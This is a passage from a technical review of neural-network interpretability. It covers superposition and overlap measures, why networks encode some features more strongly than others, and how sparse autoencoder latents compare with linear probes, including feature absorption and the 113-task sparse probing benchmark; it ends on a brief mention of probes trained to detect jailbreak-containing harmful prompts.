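D measures a vector's strength only relative to its overlap with others. The weak isolated vector has the highest possible D, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, its d′ is only 1 and a probe reads it with 69% accuracy. Doubling every vector's length doubles the signal relative to the noise but doesn't change D. A report should always give the vector's length along with D.

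A feature vector's length and D together don't determine how well a probe reads the feature. In the cat and happy example, the cat vector has length 1 and D = 1/2, the same as each vector in the opposed pair described earlier. Without noise, a linear probe reads cat perfectly, but in the opposed pair, where both features share one dimension, a linear regression can explain only half of each feature's variance. D also counts features that never appear in the dataset.

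### Dropped and diffusely shared features

A low D can mean that the network barely represents a feature, or that it represents it strongly in a crowded space. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses the feature's length to distinguish these cases. Bal trained small networks to compress between 20 and 160 equally important features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with three runs for each setting. Bal classified features with D above 0.9 as dedicated and those with D between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposed. Features with D below 0.1 were classified as dropped if their squared length was under 0.1, and as diffusely shared otherwise.

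With 20 features, Bal found that every feature was dedicated, no matter how often the features were zero. The table gives the average percentage of dedicated features in the larger sets. Its last row, which is not from Bal's results, gives the highest possible percentage if the values of D add up to at most 20.

| How often each feature is zero | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
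| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of inputs | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% of inputs | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 80–99% of inputs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest possible with the standard D | 55% | 28% | 14% |

Seven of the percentages exceed the limit, probably because the formula printed in Bal's paper has Wᵢ in the denominator where the standard formula has Ŵᵢ. The two formulas agree only for vectors of length 1. Bal gives an example with two perpendicular vectors of length 1 and a third vector, about a millionth as long, halfway between them. The printed formula gives D = 1 for the tiny vector, while the standard formula gives almost 0, because its overlap with the other two is much larger than its own length. The high percentages in the table therefore probably include many features that the networks represented weakly or not at all.

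This also affects Bal's main example of diffuse sharing. With 160 features, each zero on 99% of inputs, each feature had a D of about 0.08, and the average squared length was 1.40. Converting to the standard formula multiplies D by the squared length, which gives about 0.11. That is above Bal's cut-off of 0.1, so the features would count as superposed. It is also close to 0.125, the highest average possible when 160 features share 20 dimensions.

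Checking the length is still worthwhile, because the squared lengths alone show that the network had not dropped these features. The network's reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the error from always outputting zero. In a more crowded network, the standard D would need the same check, because with more than 10 features per dimension, the average D must fall below 0.1 even if the network represents every feature strongly.

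Bal found that another network, which compressed 32 features of decreasing importance into 8 dimensions, dropped the 10 least important. Their vectors shrank almost to zero, while the network represented the other 22 well.

Bal also warns that an undertrained network can look as if it is using superposition. In a first set of runs, the network had 20 dimensions for 20 features, enough to give each feature its own. Even so, about 8% of features counted as superposed when each feature was zero on 95% of inputs, and 82% did when each was zero on 99%. When Bal increased training from 1,500 to 8,000 steps, every feature got its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to separate, and overlap between them in a partly trained network may be temporary.

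### Scores for single neurons and whole layers

Some features line up with individual neurons, the separate entries of an activation. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define an isolation score for this. For one neuron and one feature r, the score is

s = vᵣ / (σ² + ∑ₖ≠ᵣ vₖ)

where vₖ is the variance that feature k contributes to the neuron and σ² is a fixed amount of noise. The feature's isolation score is the highest value of s over all neurons. If a feature contributes a variance of 0.6 to its best neuron, other features contribute 0.15 and the noise is 0.05, the score is 3. Two features that score above 1 can't have the same best neuron, because each would have to contribute more variance to it than the other.

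For a feature that is either present or absent, the isolation score s equals p(1 − p)d′², where p is the feature's frequency and d′ is the separation along that neuron. A score of 3 for a feature present in half the inputs means a d′ of about 3.5, enough for 96% accuracy. A feature with the same d′ that appears in one of every thousand inputs has a score of 0.012. Like variance share, the isolation score is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's frequency.

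A linear probe can read a feature well even when the feature's score is low. Suppose two independent features each have a variance of 1 and a neuron of their own, and the noise in each neuron has a variance of 0.05. Both features score 20. Rotating their directions by 45 degrees mixes the features equally in both neurons and lowers both scores to 0.91. But the directions are still perpendicular, so D is still 1 and a probe can read both features as well as before.

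The score also ignores correlations between features, and Dravid and colleagues use it only in a theoretical model. In their experiments, they looked for pairs of neurons in separately trained models that responded alike to the same inputs, because they expected well-isolated features to produce such matches. They used one matched neuron, from the language model Pythia-6.9B, to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, and it achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.98. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

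Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a whole layer represents. They run a sparse autoencoder on many inputs and calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation of all latents. The effective number of features is then

F = e^H, where H = −∑ᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 70% and the other three have 10% each, F falls to about 2.6. Four features that vary independently still need four dimensions to avoid all linear interference, however unequal their shares, so Bereska and colleagues' description of F as the number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference isn't literally true.

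One test of the measure used 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The counts from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. In an early layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000.

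F doesn't depend on directions, so it can't show which features overlap. It also varies with how researchers train the sparse autoencoder. In one test, the count kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty on latent activity was weak, but levelled off when the penalty was strong enough. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks analysed with the same settings, rather than as a literal count.

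### Whether to trust the list of directions

An overlap measurement is only as good as the list of directions it uses. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's value can be readable even when the activations don't determine a unique set of directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different latents when only the random seed differs.

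When features form a hierarchy, their directions may not be unique. Suppose "animal" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "dog" has (0.6, 0.8), and every text about a dog also activates "animal". With both values at 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). A different dictionary can produce the same activation by giving "dog" the vector (0, 0.8) and raising the value of "animal" to 1.6. The same features are active on the same texts in both dictionaries, but the cosine between "animal" and "dog" is 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second. A third dictionary could use (−0.4, 0.8) for "dog" and a value of 2 for "animal", which makes the cosine about −0.45. Peng and colleagues give the general formula for these rearrangements.

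Even with labelled data, the measured direction of a feature depends on the choice of negative examples. Subtracting the average activation for other animals from the average for dogs gives (0.6, 0.8). If the negative examples contain no animals, the difference is (1.6, 0.8), and its cosine with the animal vector rises from 0.6 to 0.89. The negative examples should therefore be of the same kind as those the probe must reject.

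Splitting one feature into several latents also changes the overlaps. Suppose "dog" has a direction of length 1 that overlaps with nothing, but a sparse autoencoder replaces it with ten latents for different breeds. If the decoder vectors of any two breeds have a cosine of 0.9, D falls from 1 to 0.12 for each latent, although the network hasn't changed. If another feature had overlapped with "dog", it would now overlap with ten latents instead of one.

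Co-activity-weighted overlap is less sensitive to splitting. If the ten latents together contribute the same amount to each activation as the original feature did, they cause the same total interference in a probe for some other feature. In a probe for "dog" itself, though, researchers have to count all ten latents as signal, or they will mistake part of the feature for interference.

A single latent can also respond to unrelated features. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, these three topics mostly had separate latents. In GPT-2 small, Bal compared 83 concepts with the latents of a published sparse autoencoder and found that a few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A probe's overlap with such a latent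 doesn't identify which feature the probe is confusing with its target.

Peng and colleagues argue that there may still be one correct list of what they call atomic features. Their theory assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of M directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative value. It also assumes that the directions are distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out, and that the inputs thoroughly cover the possible combinations of K features.

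Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same distinctness condition can reproduce all the activations with fewer features per input. The only one with the same M and K is the original, up to the order of its features. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K features for some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary that uses K features per input, so it doesn't exclude every way of splitting features.

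A sparse autoencoder usually has fewer latents than the network has features and reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for this case. A dictionary with m latents approximately recovers a feature's direction if the feature is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The dictionary must also use the right number of latents per input and have a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. Finally, each feature must sometimes appear without each of the others. "Dog" and "animal" fail this last condition because every dog is an animal. A separate theorem covers such hierarchies, but it guarantees only that the latents activate on the right inputs, not that their directions match the features.

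The theory predicts that common features reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that convert texts into vectors, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents and counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 73% of the directions in the Gemini model's 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, compared with about 69% for the Nemotron model.

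Between sparse autoencoder dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. This suggests that sparse autoencoders recover something more stable than a dataset's main directions of variation. It doesn't establish that the matching directions are atomic, and the tests used final text embeddings rather than a language model's intermediate activations.

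A cosine of 0.7 between matched features is also too low to guarantee that they overlap similarly with other features. Two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, so a third direction can be perpendicular to one and have a cosine of up to 0.71 with the other. Researchers can test how much a feature's weighted overlap depends on the dictionary by recalculating it with dictionaries of several sizes and random seeds. If the results vary widely, the measured variance of the probe's output is a better guide to the total interference, since it doesn't depend on any dictionary.

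## Why training encodes some features more strongly than others

One feature can shift a network's activation three times as far as another, even when the network has learned both equally well and a linear probe can read both perfectly. The larger shift can arise because the network learned that feature earlier, trained on more examples of it, or had more ways to compute it.

### An easy feature and a hard one

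In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network on strings of random bits to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one bit, repeated across four inputs. The hard feature was the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The two features were independent, and each had its own output and equaled 1 in half the examples.

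In the network described earlier, both outputs reached perfect accuracy on new inputs, but the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The variance figures come from *Representation biases*, a follow-up by the same group. Because both features are equally common, the gap means the easy one moves the activation about 3.2 times as far as the hard one.

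Methods that rank directions by variance can reveal the gap, but probe accuracy can't. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the network got the easy feature right every time. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

Before any training, a linear readout of the last hidden layer could already identify the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy. The feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Some growth is expected, because the training loss keeps falling as correct outputs become more confident, but that doesn't explain the timing.

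Shared neurons may partly explain why networks encode some features more strongly than others. In one network, the neurons in which the hard feature, parity, ended up explaining the most variance were those in which the easy feature had explained the most at the start. The variance that the easy feature explained in these neurons increased as the network learned parity. In networks trained on four features at once, adding easy features reduced the variance explained by the others, while adding hard features increased the variance explained by easier ones. How strongly a network encodes a feature therefore depends partly on what else it is learning.

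### Learning order and the many ways to compute a feature

Lampinen and colleagues separated the effects of difficulty and learning order by training some networks on parity alone until they had mastered it, then adding the easy feature. Parity explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The easy feature's final lead was smaller than when networks learned both features together. Training on the easy feature first changed little, since networks learn it first anyway.

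Networks may learn parity late because its two classes differ only in complicated statistics. *Position* (2026) summarizes evidence that networks first learn differences between class means, then differences in covariance, and only later more complicated statistics. With random bits, the two classes of a four-bit parity have identical means and covariances, and any three of the four bits give no information about the parity.

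The other part of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is 1. The table shows four neurons that a network might use.

| X | Y | XOR | At least one | Both | Only X | Only Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
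| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two networks could compute the XOR of X and Y using different pairs of neurons. One could subtract "both" from "at least one", and the other could add "only X" and "only Y". A linear probe would read XOR perfectly from either pair. But if all four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in each pair, and the rest comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value. The first pair has the same activations for X alone as for Y alone, and the second has the same activations for neither as for both, so no decoder could fully convert one network's activations into the other's.

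Four-bit parity can be even more diluted. Suppose four neurons detect whether at least one, two, three and four of the bits are 1, respectively. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second and fourth gives the parity exactly, but parity explains only a seventh of the variance in these neurons. If all four neurons instead copied a single bit, that bit would explain all of their variance.

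Lampinen and colleagues tested for dilution by replacing the parity value in the reverse regression with 16 labels, one for each pattern of the four bits. Any function of those bits is a linear function of the labels, so this version also counts variance from the intermediate steps.

| Training | Easy feature compared with parity | Easy feature compared with all 16 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature dominates | Large gap remains |
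| Parity first | Smaller gap, but easy feature still dominates | No gap, or a slight lead for the patterns |

Learning order and dilution together close the gap between the easy and hard features, though neither does so alone. But this comparison favours the hard feature, because its 16 bit patterns give the regression 15 independent predictors, while the easy feature gives it one. Even in untrained networks, the patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did. The result therefore shows that the network strongly encodes the bits that determine parity, but parity itself may still produce only a small shift.

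### Frequency, position and number of values

Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on two easy and two hard features. In each pair, one feature had the value 1 in half the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four features perfectly, but the rarer feature in each pair explained less variance. They suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features affect more of the training updates.

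But even if the common and rare features shifted the activation by the same distance, the common one would explain about 2.8 times as much variance. To find out whether training encoded the rare feature more weakly, we would have to compare how far each one shifts the activation.

In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, a feature's position in the output sequence can affect how strongly the network encodes it. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read a string of letters and then output eight features of it one after another, in an order randomized across 128 datasets. In the last layer before the output, features output earlier generally explained more variance. Position had little effect in the last layer of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the string. The researchers measured each feature at the step where the network output it, so the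 eight features weren't competing for space in a single activation.

The number of values a feature can take also seems to matter. In one paper on transformers trained on simple English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural. The paper points out that each possible value has its own output. A feature with many values also gives the regression more predictors, which could explain some of the difference.

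### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

A network can encode a harder feature more strongly than an easier one. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Ordinary convolutional networks encoded colour most strongly, as expected, since a single pixel is enough to determine it. ResNets, whose residual connections carry a layer's input directly to later layers, encoded shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first and shape last.

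Residual connections alone don't explain the reversal, because adding them to the bit-string network left the easy feature dominant. The ResNets also switched to representing colour and texture more strongly when the task had only two classes per feature and the images contained two irrelevant objects. The dominant feature can also change between layers of the same network. In transformers given strings of nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance in the last encoder layer, but the type of the first bracket, the simplest feature, explained the most near the output.

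The choice of optimizer, the rule for updating weights, made little difference in the bit-string network unless training also used dropout, which randomly silences neurons. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam and several other optimizers ended up encoding the hard feature slightly more strongly, while those trained with plain gradient descent or AdaGrad still favoured the easy one. The reversal appeared only at the very end of training. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble the stage before this reversal, because developers rarely train them to full convergence. Dropout didn't reverse the pattern in the transformers trained on letter strings. The gap between the easy and hard features was larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller initial weights, but width had little effect. Kutluozen and colleagues found that weight decay also has an influence, pushing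 features into high-variance directions.

Some features are so difficult that a network doesn't learn them in the time available. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with simpler networks on parities of increasing length. Transformers tolerated noisy labels better but learned long parities poorly, while the simpler networks improved steadily with more data. Doubling the transformer's width and training steps while giving it 30 times as much data made it less accurate, because the greater variety of examples slowed its learning.

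Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the simpler networks and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. It also measures accuracy, not encoding strength. Still, it means that a probe may score low on a complex feature simply because the network never learned that feature.

### Features that predict the same label

Paren notes that researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. Some define simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, and others by the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), which led to the 2024 experiments, defines it by how well a linear probe reads the feature before training.

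Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. Linear probes read all three features above chance in the upper layers of untrained networks, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to read, unless probe accuracy was already at its maximum. Probes read the other two features less accurately than before training, but still above chance.

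When two features each predicted the label perfectly, colour was more readable than shape, and shape more readable than texture, the same order as in untrained networks. In some layers, the less readable feature was even harder to read than before training. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature was useless for the training task, because the network may have relied on another feature that predicted the same labels.

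Networks can even rely more on the less predictive of two features. In a separate experiment on strings of bits, Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature matching the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more, although using the hard feature alone would have been more accurate. Probes read the hard feature reliably only when the networks were using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, which suggests that the hard feature was largely missing from the activations rather than stored in a form that linear probes couldn't read.

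These networks had only 256 training examples, and the two features competed to predict one label. The 2024 experiments removed that competition by giving each feature its own output. The easy feature still dominated the activations, so competition for a label can't be the whole explanation.

This imbalance can bias a probe. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, and trained classifiers on their activations to predict a new label that matched both features equally often. When the match was weak, the classifiers relied on the two features about equally, but as it became stronger they relied increasingly on the easy one. A linear probe is also a classifier trained on activations, so if its training labels correlate with two features, it will probably read the more strongly encoded one, whatever the researchers meant it to read. Regularization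 makes this more likely because it penalizes large weights, and a feature that shifts the activations more can be read with smaller weights.

### Evidence from language models

Language models also learn some features much earlier than others. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The table gives the first training step at which accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%.

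| What distinguishes the two classes | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 1,000 | 96% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | 5,000 | 77% |
| Whether the sentence is well formed | 6,000 | 77% |

The fixed threshold exaggerates the delay. If chance is 50%, the first probe has made only 43% of its eventual gain when it reaches 70% accuracy, while the third has made 74%. Features that improved at the same relative rate would therefore still cross the threshold at different times. Probe accuracy also doesn't directly measure encoding strength, though the order is consistent with the results from small networks.

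In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) give evidence about frequency that doesn't depend on variance share. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they used a single linear map plus a constant to approximate how the model gets from one activation to another, such as from the activation for "Miles Davis" to the one that produces "trumpet". They then tested how often editing the musician's activation with this map changed the model's answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar".

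The success rate correlated with how often the two names in each fact appeared together in the training data (correlation of 0.82). It averaged above 90% once the names had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that had passed the threshold early in training usually already had a good linear map. Early learning and high frequency are hard to separate because a common fact reaches any given count sooner. The evidence is also correlational, so common relations may be easier to learn for other reasons.

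*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes that a model strongly encodes the language of a text when the language is easy to recognize and knowing it helps with prediction. If the paper is right, a probe for French in a multilingual model benefits from both conditions, and its high score is weak evidence of how well a probe would read a subtler feature. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) repeats examples that a small model is slow to learn in order to even out the learning process, which reduced the larger model's error on new text. If learning order matters as much in language models as in small networks, repeating difficult examples should also make a model encode different features at more similar strengths.

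Surface features don't dominate every layer. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) gave language models 20 programming problems to solve in several programming languages. In the middle layers, what a program computed explained more of the variance than the language it was written in. Language mattered more in the earlier and later layers, and in a control model it dominated throughout. A feature that looks weak in the last layer may therefore be much stronger a few layers earlier.

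### Whether this is a bias

*Representation biases* considers whether "bias" is the right word, since the easy and hard features require different computations. The differences in encoding strength also have real effects. In the bit-string network, for example, flipping the hard feature's output took a smaller change to the activation than flipping the easy feature's output. The paper argues that researchers' conclusions, at least, are biased, because many common methods treat a feature's variance as a measure of its importance.

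The directions in which activations vary most don't necessarily affect the output most. The bit-string network's last hidden layer has 64 dimensions but feeds only two outputs, so changes in at least 62 independent directions have no effect on the outputs, however much the activations vary along them. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested whether high-variance directions matter most in six language models. Steering along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output only about a fifth as much as steering along random ones. The mismatch appeared in the final layer of GPT-2 models, but in Pythia and Qwen models the highest-variance directions were roughly the ones that affected the output most.

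A feature's being unimportant is therefore only one possible reason that it is weakly encoded. The checklist includes five others, and more than one can apply. Parity, for example, was complex, learned late and spread over several directions.

| Possible explanation | What to check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is rare | Compare the length of δ with that of a common feature of similar difficulty | If the lengths are similar, rarity has lowered only the variance share. A shorter δ suggests that the network saw too few examples |
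| The network learned it late | Measure δ and the probe's accuracy at saved checkpoints | Both reach half their final gain later than they do for stronger features |
| It is complex | Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network | The probe is near chance on the untrained copy but works on the trained network |
| It is spread over several directions | Run a reverse regression on every pattern of the inputs that determine the feature | The patterns explain much more variance than the feature alone, and more than they do in an untrained copy |
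| It is redundant with another feature | Test the probe on inputs where the two features disagree, in both the trained network and an untrained copy | The feature is harder to read from the trained network |

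## When a probe and a sparse autoencoder disagree about a feature

A linear probe can read a feature almost perfectly from activations even when no single latent in a sparse autoencoder trained on them can. A latent can also look specific to a feature, because every text that strongly activates it contains the feature, but still miss many other texts that contain it. Either mismatch may be caused by how the autoencoder learns or what information the probe uses, rather than by the network itself.

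### Words that start with S

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to name a word's first letter and trained a logistic probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models, for the latents whose encoder vectors were most similar to each probe vector. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out, but no autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

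In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, which could mean 81% precision and 81% recall (detection rate), or perfect precision and 68% recall. It missed "short", for example, which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell.

A different latent, 1085, activated on "short" and its variants. The cosine between its decoder vector and the probe vector was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

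The autoencoder therefore still encoded the information that "short" starts with S, but in the latent for the word itself. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the vector f₁ represents the feature "starts with S" and f₂ represents the feature "is the word 'short'", and the two vectors are perpendicular with length 1. The word "short" produces the activation f₁ + f₂, and other words that start with S produce f₁. One dictionary gives each feature its own latent. Another gives the "short" latent the decoder vector f₁ + f₂ and changes the S latent's encoder vector from f₁ to f₁ − f₂, which makes the S latent inactive on "short".

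| Input | Separate: S latent | Separate: "short" latent | Absorbing: S latent | Absorbing: "short" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Another word starting with S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but a standard sparse autoencoder's training loss also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of its latents' values. If a fraction p of inputs have both features and a fraction q have only the general one, the average sum is 2p + q for the separate dictionary and p + q for the absorbing one. With the general feature on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, absorption lowers the average sum from 0.30 to 0.25.

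Training can also reach this solution gradually. If the S latent's encoder vector is f₁ − δf₂ and the "short" latent's decoder vector is f₂ + δf₁, reconstruction stays perfect for any δ from 0 to 1, while the penalty falls steadily as δ rises. Many autoencoders require decoder vectors to have length 1, so the absorbing latent would need a value of √2 to write f₁ + f₂. The average sum would then be 0.27, still lower than with separate latents. Training similarly favors absorption in autoencoders that limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their values, because absorption frees a place for another latent.

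Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training autoencoders on artificial activations with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the first absorbed the second.

The effect doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's latent had a value of 1.00 when that feature appeared alone and 0.67 when both were present. In another test, where the general feature varied in strength, the value fell to 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the general feature in the 0.22 cases.

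The network still encodes "starts with S" in the same direction for every such word. A linear probe can use that direction on "short" too, so absorption lowers the latent's recall but not the probe's. Absorption produces one of the alternative dictionaries that a hierarchy allows, as in the earlier example of dogs and animals.

### Width, sparsity and splitting

Researchers measure an autoencoder's sparsity by its L0, the average number of latents active on each token. In the first-letter tests, autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, however, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

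To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if removing one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's vector pointed slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

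The absorption rate was higher in sparser autoencoders, and higher in those with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. One likely reason for the size effect is that a larger dictionary has more latents for individual words, and each can absorb a general feature. All the language-model autoencoders tested showed absorption, including some trained on Qwen and Llama models. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it doesn't count cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed feature.

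It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that avoids this problem by measuring each latent's contribution along the probe's direction instead of removing latents from the model.

Sparsity can also eliminate latents for specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses when an autoencoder would represent a family such as fruit by one shared direction instead of separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. If k members of the family are active and each has a distinctive part of size α, sharing gives a lower loss when the sparsity penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two members with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Above that threshold, a probe for apples could work well even though no latent is specific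 to apples.

Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They used sparse probing, which meant retraining the L probe on only the most useful latents. Using two latents instead of one raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Two latents therefore recovered most of what a single one missed, whereas recovering an absorbed feature might take a separate latent for every word.

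### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

First letters are unusually simple features, so results on them don't show how often latents do worse than probes on features that researchers might want to detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, from identifying a politician's name to deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. The comparison mainly used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text.

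They trained each sparse probe, a logistic regression, on the latents whose average values differed most between the classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They expected this restriction to help when data was scarce or unreliable, since a probe with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Their main comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", measures how much a researcher gains by having sparse probes available. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods applied to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and then with sparse probes added.

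| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5–95% of examples positive | No meaningful average gain |
| Noisy labels | 0–50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
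| Changed inputs | Translated or altered texts in 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression when labels were noisy or inputs had changed, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data in those cases.

In one of the translated tasks, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, and it did not activate at all on the French translation of the phrase. Its strongest English examples would not have revealed this failure.

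A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objected that using layer 20 for every task favours ordinary probes. A few latents might capture a concept well at another layer but not at layer 20. A sparse probe would then do badly at layer 20, while an ordinary probe could still combine many weakly related features. A fairer test would let each method choose from several layers. The person who replied agreed in principle but expected it to make little difference.

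The objection has some merit, since Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the ordinary methods performed best there. But they also used test results to choose the autoencoders and the number of latents, which slightly favoured the sparse probes. The study is good evidence that sparse probes offered little practical benefit at that layer, but weaker evidence that the network had no matching features elsewhere.

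The choice of tokens also affects the comparison. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's highest value over the whole text instead of its value at the last token, and the share on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes learn which tokens mattered. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that positive and negative results from different studies need not conflict, since the studies pool tokens, select latents and set baselines differently.

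Newer autoencoders haven't changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of autoencoder that beat existing ones on SAEBench, another collection of sparse probing tests, but did only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

### Harmful intent and answerable questions

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse probes would generalize better than ordinary ones when detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Others contained harmful-looking text but asked for something harmless, such as a word count. They tested generalization on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which used different jailbreaks.

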